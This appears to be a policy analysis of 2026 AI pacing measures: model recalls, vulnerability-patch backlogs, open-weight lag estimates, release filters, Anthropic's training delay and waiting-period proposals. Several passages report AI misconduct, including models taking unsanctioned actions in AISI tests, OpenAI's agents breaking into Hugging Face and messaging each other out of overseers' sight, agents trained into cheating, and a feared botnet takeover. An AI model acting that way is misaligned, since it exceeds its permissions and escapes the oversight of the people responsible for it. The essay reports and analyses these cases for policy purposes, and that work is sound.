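Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

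The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the public record of the technical dispute comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the recall barely hindered attackers, who could have done the same with other models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases, but it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

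The recall showed that a developer can withdraw a closed model, one that runs only on computers the developer controls, within hours. It also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, although the order did not affect older models. The government let a selected group of US organizations regain access first, on 26 June. A limit on release can therefore give a government the power to decide which hospitals, banks and software companies get the best defensive tools.

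### How many flaws people repaired

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. As of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, according to Openwall (2026), a security site for open-source software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the finds but thought there was "something fishy" in how few had led to patches. He also objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without giving details.

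By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share with a patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog had grown by much more. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still without a known patch.

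This overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers can reasonably leave many minor flaws alone, and they may fix flaws without telling anyone. But the process is still slow. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the rest were probably already known, but Anthropic admits that it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Several maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

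About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's patch total with the detailed ledger behind it (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic claimed 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had assessed, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five reports from Mythos and judged only one to be a real security flaw. In 18 other cases, someone had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

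Garrity's company competes for attention in the same market, but he works from Anthropic's own data and still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws. His figures suggest fewer dangerous flaws waiting, and fewer confirmed repairs, than the headline numbers imply.

Companies that repair their own code do far better. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A staged release therefore helps Mozilla or Microsoft much more than a volunteer who maintains a small library. More time would help the volunteer only if someone also paid people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation for this purpose.

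### How long before others catch up

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the greatest concern because anyone can remove their safeguards and run them without monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up by matching each one to an earlier closed model with similar cyber capabilities and comparing their release dates.

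The best open-weight model that AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates a lag of about four months across AI capabilities in general.

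AISI trusts the long simulations less because it has only a few of them, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The table applies these figures to Mythos Preview, for a flaw that someone found and reported on the first day.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the restricted launch |
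|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its partners | 7 April | 0 |
| Maintainers patch the flaw, at Anthropic's average of two weeks | 21 April | 14 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with filters | 9 June | 63 |
| Researchers may publish the flaw under the 90-day convention | 6 July | 90 |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, at a lag of four months | 7 August | 122 |
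| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, at a lag of seven months | 7 November | 214 |

There was enough time to patch this flaw. Even at the shorter lag, the normal process ends a month before attackers have an equivalent open-weight model. But the two-week average is probably optimistic, because it counts only flaws that have already been patched. At the shorter lag, defenders would have had about a month to patch a flaw found in July, and most of the thousands of flaws in the queue had no patch in November. Fable 5 did not end the head start in June, provided its filters held.

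It is less certain whether an open-weight model has caught up. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with weights due for release at the end of July. According to The Decoder, it was the best open-weight model at hacking but still far behind the leading US models. The test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measured how far each model got toward a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of this work. So no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at the time of the test, as expected if open-weight models lag by more than four months. Later models could have closed the gap.

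AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for models as strong as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April. Open-weight developers may need longer to reproduce a jump of that size. Anthropic expected others to need six to twelve months to build models of the Mythos class, but GPT-5.5 came from a rival company in the same month as Mythos Preview. Either GPT-5.5 fell well short of that class despite its jump, or Anthropic's estimate was too long.

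Once attackers can download a strong model, they can also use it cheaply. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's two thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, a model is High in hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

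OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. The 2025 text of its safety rules called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another company released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, but it still applied the Critical rating to Astra.

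OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the rating as a precaution. Astra reached the next threshold about seven months later:

- On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.
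- On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.
- On 3 September it began giving Astra to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and other customers to follow within days.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the filters through a program called Daybreak.

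Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to defenders, and the public got a similar model nine weeks later. OpenAI released Astra to the public almost at once and held back only its hacking skills. Both companies now give the public a filtered model and approved defenders a less restricted one. This lets ordinary users benefit sooner, but it gives defenders a head start only while the filters work. Most defenders still get only the filtered model. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need the strongest defensive tools, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations by June.

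AISI's results suggest that safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High, could keep its level of narrow skill from attackers for only about four months. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks four months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released. With the same lag, an open-weight model would match Astra between early January and early April 2027, although AISI's warning about large jumps applies here too.

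The Critical threshold also counts against the common claim. Hacking is a leading example of misuse, yet OpenAI's rules require protection against it before release, when theft, misuse by staff and accidents in testing are already possible. Secure storage and well-isolated test environments help against all of these, so a limit on internal use can reduce both misuse and misalignment. But such a threshold slows development only if the safeguards are late. In Astra's case, OpenAI paused some work in August and was selling the model four weeks after its first warning.

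### Why biology needs more time

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people against an engineered virus takes much longer. Discussing how AI could speed up medicine, Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass through US or European regulation. That is 12 to 24 times the follower lag that AISI measured for hacking. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, but the first COVID-19 vaccines still reached the public about a year after scientists identified the virus, which is longer than the lag.

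The Institute for Progress (IFP) says such a field may be "offense-dominant", meaning that defenders cannot develop or deploy protection in time to meet a new threat. It notes that models can already design working virus genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Giving defenders the model first accomplishes less here, because a few months may be enough to patch a browser but are rarely enough to produce an approved drug. Early access could still help with the faster defenses that the Windows on Theory essay recommends, such as DNA screening.

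Anthropic has accordingly set Fable 5's biology filters so broadly that Opus 4.8 answers most requests about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones. One reason was an experiment on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic plans to give a small number of approved researchers access without these filters, so the restriction will mainly affect biologists without that access.

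*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested how much AI helps someone do harm in a real laboratory. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

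The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

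The trial provides little evidence about models released since, which are much more capable. It also tested novices, whereas Anthropic says it is concerned that well-funded groups could use its newest models for dangerous research. People with laboratory skills may gain more than novices from a model's good scientific advice, because they can carry it out. No comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared, so companies are basing biology limits on tests of the models' knowledge and reasoning, with little evidence of what people can do with the models.

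AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities. The lag in biology might be longer or shorter. If open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology, filters on closed models will delay access to dangerous knowledge for far less time than most medical countermeasures need.

### Theft, copying and open weights

Attackers can get around a limit on release by stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) or by gaining unauthorized access. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. If so, limiting release to about 50 partners did not keep the model secure. IFP wants US agencies to agree on standards for protecting weights from theft, and Amodei wants strong security to be mandatory for the most advanced developers.

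Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and one of Fable 5's classifiers looks for them. The filters on hacking may also help, because a competitor cannot train on answers that the model never gives. This might be part of the reason Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, filtered release could keep competitors behind for longer in the most dangerous skills.

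The third way around the limit is an open-weight release by another developer, which no limit on Anthropic or OpenAI can prevent and nobody can undo.

Slower capability development can therefore help against misuse too, but only if enough developers take part. Suppose the leading companies will reach the next big jump in hacking skill in January, and open-weight developers will reach it in May. If only the leaders wait three months, they reach it in April, and the others still reach it in May unless they depend on copying the leaders. Defenders then have the new model for one month before the others catch up, instead of four. If every developer waits three months, the leaders reach it in April and the others in August. Defenders keep their four-month head start and gain three more months to fix the vulnerabilities that existing models have already found.

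In July 2026, Altman made a similar argument for a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes him saying that the industry may have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Hardening means patching software, improving security and preparing for attacks, which are mostly defenses against misuse. Altman was therefore recommending slower development for a kind of harm that, according to the common claim, calls for slower deployment.

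The usual objection to slowing AI development is that defenders need better models too. In 2026 this objection was weak for open-source software, because 37,966 possible flaws had already accumulated and people had confirmed and reported only a fraction of them. A model that was better at finding flaws would mainly have added to this backlog. The objection would be stronger if new models could also check and repair flaws reliably. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches for their own code, and Anthropic is discussing with other organizations how to do more of this work for open-source projects. If they succeed, each new model could reduce the backlog, and slowing development would hurt defenders more.

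## Anthropic's separate limits on training, internal use and release in November 2026

The limits on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra mostly governed who could use a finished model. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, restricted its own staff's use of a new one, and paused the general release of new frontier models, giving a reason for each. It also decided not to use any new frontier model to help build later ones during the new model's first two weeks. Amodei announced these limits on 30 November in a second essay on pacing, which also proposed a federal law.

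Anthropic mostly aimed its release limit at misuse and its earlier limits at misalignment, as the common claim implies. The exception is the training delay, which Anthropic adopted partly to keep the finished model from being stolen.

### What Anthropic limited, and why

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining (the initial run on a vast body of text) for its next generation from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Customers will not see the model until well after training starts.

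Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has so far used the delay to set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replace some outside software with its own, and review training data to improve alignment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of which its own models found. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads.

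The staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay does. Smaller-scale research continues, so capabilities staff can look for better methods now and use them in the January run, but fewer people will be doing that work.

For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on improving future models, though work on safety and security can go ahead. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls it an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

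Anthropic also held back a new model from most internal work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that the company limited the model's use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". Anthropic had reason to worry that a model would take actions nobody authorized. In late July the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

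The pause on release guards against misuse and lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which Amodei said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson opens by applying the six weeks to the release of a finished model, but the passage he quotes describes the pause on release separately, with no end date.

The scope of the pause is unclear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating its top models in recent months. Either the pause began after 9 November or Anthropic does not count such updates as new frontier models.

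| What Anthropic limited | For how long | Stated reason | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Recursive self-improvement | Safety and security work |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | Unauthorized actions by the model | Limited use and testing |
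| General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Misuse | Sale of existing models |

The training delay therefore has two reasons, each from a different threat model. The alignment work addresses misalignment, and protecting the weights addresses misuse by thieves, whom a release limit cannot stop.

Theft is also the better-supported reason. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month", meant to strengthen protection against theft, in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October. Companies can be held legally responsible for false statements in a prospectus. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, as they seem to, Anthropic limited training at least partly because of the risk of misuse.

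### Why extra time is worth more now than in 2023

How much a delay helps depends on the work people do during it. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause then would have achieved little, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. It compares studying those models to learn how a dangerous AI might go wrong to doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do cheat and break into systems, so researchers can study real examples of these failures.

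Two developments in the summer of 2026 convinced Amodei that the extra time had become necessary as well as useful. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that are more capable than those but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

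Amodei's argument about 2023 is convincing for alignment research but weaker for the other risks. A year's delay then would have given software maintainers, biosecurity agencies and schools another year to prepare, regardless of how much researchers could learn from the models of the time. He does say that more time would allow more public deliberation, which was equally true in 2023.

If stronger models make better subjects for safety research, there will always be a case for delaying later rather than now, because next year's models will be better subjects than this year's. Amodei's argument therefore works only if there is a range in which models are advanced enough to learn from but not yet too dangerous to study, and if today's models are inside it. His 6 to 12 months is a guess at where that range ends, and he offers no test a company could use to tell when it has reached the end.

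If he is right about the range, the best limit holds back stronger models while leaving current ones available to safety researchers. The training delay does this, and so does the two-week rule, because it exempts safety work.

### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait than the one his company has adopted. Under his proposal, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a company that has trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could then extend that period substantially.

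Amodei wants a waiting period because he thinks a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be hard to define. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, and he sees no danger in that. At the other extreme, a model could design its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor could do the same. He calls this "full RSI", says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and thinks no company should attempt it. A waiting period sets a limit between these extremes without requiring anyone to decide which uses of AI in research are acceptable.

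He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company waits W days after finishing a model and then needs B days to build the next one with that model's help, it can complete at most 365 / (W + B) generations a year.

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
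| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0 | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

When model generations are half a year apart, a 14-day wait hardly matters. As AI shortens the building time, the wait takes up a larger share of each cycle. In the extreme case where building takes no time, only the wait limits the pace, so a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 14-day wait about 26. Anthropic's 14-day rule would therefore do very little against the runaway process it is meant to prevent, unless Anthropic lengthens the wait first.

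The table is too optimistic about the wait in assuming that work on the next model stops while the company waits. In practice researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this in a simulation using the latest model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

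Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a cruder and higher estimate. He assumed that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and that no progress would happen during the waits, so a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Amodei. The simulation supports him on the second, since it gives less than half as much time.

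Both results depend on guesses about how AI progress will unfold, and nobody has been able to test a takeoff model against a real takeoff. But the reason for the small effect does not depend on the details. During a wait, a company loses only the advantage of its newest model over the previous one, so waiting will be most effective when a new model is a big improvement and least effective when companies advance in many small steps. Even with a 60-day wait, the simulated delay is about a third of a year, compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

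Companies could also improve their models in small steps to avoid the wait. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, and lawmakers would have to decide whether an update like that counts as "significantly" more capable. If regulators compared each model only with the previous one, a company might never have to wait.

A limit on all AI help in research would do more to slow Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. If so, Anthropic without any AI help would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier. This figure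 is rough, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, it suggests that using the newest model in its first weeks accounts for a small part of the speedup.

The wait is also meant to let people study a model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks may also be too short for this, since OpenAI needed about ten weeks after its agents' first notes to each other to understand what the agents were doing. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered most or all of that period, but it would have helped only if someone had been looking at the agents' behavior.

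### Amodei's five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. According to Parekh, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
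2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test and audit the models. They could block a release or internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A regulator would pace the frontier as a whole.

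Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. It has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture.

The proposals for risk assessment and testing would cover training and internal use as well as release. A regulator with these powers could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026 if OpenAI had told it about the message board.

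Johnson reports that Amodei is open to two ways of carrying out the fifth principle. Government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. A company that does the safety work can go ahead, whereas a cap on computing power slows companies however careful they are.

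But a cap is easier to enforce because inspectors can measure computing power. Judging whether safety has kept up with capability requires knowledge that even the developers may lack. OpenAI lacked it while training was making its agents more likely to cheat. Amodei suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. The results would then depend on whether the center had enough skilled staff and independence from the companies.

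Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas some proposals in Washington would stop states from regulating AI at all. Under his proposal, following the law would not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and strongly agrees with them, although he criticizes Anthropic's strategy as a whole.

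Neither the five principles nor Anthropic's own measures limit adoption, although economic disruption was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slower pace. Slower frontier development would give workers and employers more time to adjust, but the plan includes no steps to help them in that time.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic used to have a rule that could have forced a delay like the one in November. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined safety levels with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged that if its models became more capable than its protections allowed for, it would pause training until the protections caught up.

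The policy came to have separate standards for deployment, which covered misuse by people with access to the model, and security, which covered theft of the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of both to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or other unconventional weapons. The versions in force that year also required stronger security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. So Anthropic was already setting different limits for different risks, much as it did in November 2026.

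Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of this with published safety plans and regular risk reports. It also dropped the pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful ones may take the lead, and the careful company loses whatever influence it had.

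Anthropic also removed the rule just before it might have mattered. In November, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin reports. The six-week delay came at about the same time, but it was voluntary. Anthropic had set the condition for a pause in advance under the old pledge, but it now decides when to begin a delay and whether its progress is good enough to end one.

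Amodei's fifth principle would bring back something close to the old pledge, as a law binding every leading company. This is a reasonable response to the problem that led Anthropic to drop the pledge, since a company that has to pause loses less if its rivals have to pause too. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June 2026, when it asked for a coordinated, verifiable way of slowing down, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The November measures depart from that position because Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone else.

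### Are the limits too weak?

Häggström thinks that a company that fears it is on a path to destroying the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. He objects in particular that Anthropic will observe 14 days on its own but wants 60 to 90 days only if the law imposes them on everyone.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, calls the essay a step in the right direction but doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If it takes many years, the United States cannot wait alone, because its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

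Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks it can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. A few months well spent could matter a great deal if the right choices can make the risks "very small", but six weeks would make little difference if the problem needs a decade of research. The evidence does not settle this, though the Hugging Face incident and the breaches by Anthropic's own models are reasons to doubt that developers are close to a solution.

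Another complaint is that outsiders cannot verify the limits. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work under the two-week rule. Safety work is hard to separate from product work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The best available reply is that evaluators with employee-like access should be able to see when a training run starts. In September Amodei described evaluators as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, and trust Anthropic to let them publish what they find.

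Tech Trenches also suspects that the delay was good publicity for a company that had joined the stock market 11 days earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. The rise is only weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a costly sacrifice, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy.

In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That was almost three times as long as the six-week delay to pretraining. But Anthropic could use Mythos while the public waited, whereas postponing pretraining leaves Anthropic without the model too.

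### Who gains if only some companies slow down

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the proposed law would protect the companies already at the frontier, because they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that the plan gives officials a "kill switch" without asking who would control those officials.

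His first objection is weaker against a law limited to frontier companies, because a start-up that builds products on existing models would be exempt. How much the objection applies to a company trying to reach the frontier depends on the meaning of "significantly greater capabilities". If regulators compare a new model with the best model anywhere, a company that is still catching up never has to wait, so the rule favors challengers. If they compare it with the company's own previous model, every company has to wait and the leaders keep their lead.

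The objection about officials is stronger, because the US government explained so little when it recalled Fable 5 in June. Letting officials block training as well as release would make such an order far more powerful, so the law would need clear criteria and a right of appeal.

The most practical objection is that rivals will carry on. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half the lead. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

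Amodei's answer is the "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. OpenAI's agreement to allow at least some form of evaluators gives this some support. Delays are a harder test of the idea because, while an evaluator takes little of a company's time, a delay uses up part of its lead, which is what its competitors want. Mowshowitz adds that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also drives the race it wants to slow.

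OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A shared measure like this could help companies agree on a pace and decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable. But it covers only base models, so a company could greatly improve its models through later training without the measure reflecting it.

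China is the harder case, because American law would not bind its companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. The analysis compares two ways of slowing down:

- If the United States restricts computing power or the use of AI in research, it gives up part of its lead but probably does not lose it.
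- If American companies hold finished models back for longer, they probably keep their lead and may even extend it, because Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from.

In simulation, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about four months. That would fit within a lead of six to seven months even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, but it would use up more than half of the lead. A longer wait would need either an agreement with China or stricter export controls on chips, which Amodei also supports. The size of the lead is uncertain. According to Freedom Bunker, a Chinese model published on 4 November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality, only two months after Astra's release.

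ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that Anthropic's pause on release, which is meant to prevent misuse, also gives foreign developers less to copy. That could win back part of the time lost to the training delay. A deployment limit on the leading developer would thus slow capability development among its followers. The effect would be modest if only one company held back, since Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's and Google's models instead.

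The pause may also concentrate power further, since Anthropic can keep using models that its customers cannot. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI who say both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. Anthropic's two-week rule and its limits on internal deployment narrow that gap a little, because they temporarily keep its own staff from fully using the new model.

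## Proposals to slow AI research while widening AI use

Anthropic's November limits still left its staff with models that its customers could not use. Two American groups had proposed nearly the reverse in response to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and a report by IFP both set out plans under which companies would do less research on their next models and let the public use existing ones more. If the common claim is right, such plans should reduce the danger from misaligned AI but make misuse and job losses worse.

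### What the letter asks for

An open letter from employees of leading AI companies appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full, and 1,224 employees had signed it by then. They wrote that their employers could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools and institutions for managing the pace of AI development across the whole frontier.

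The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The text they signed calls for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei and Pachocki signed. Support was lower among ordinary staff. An early count put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

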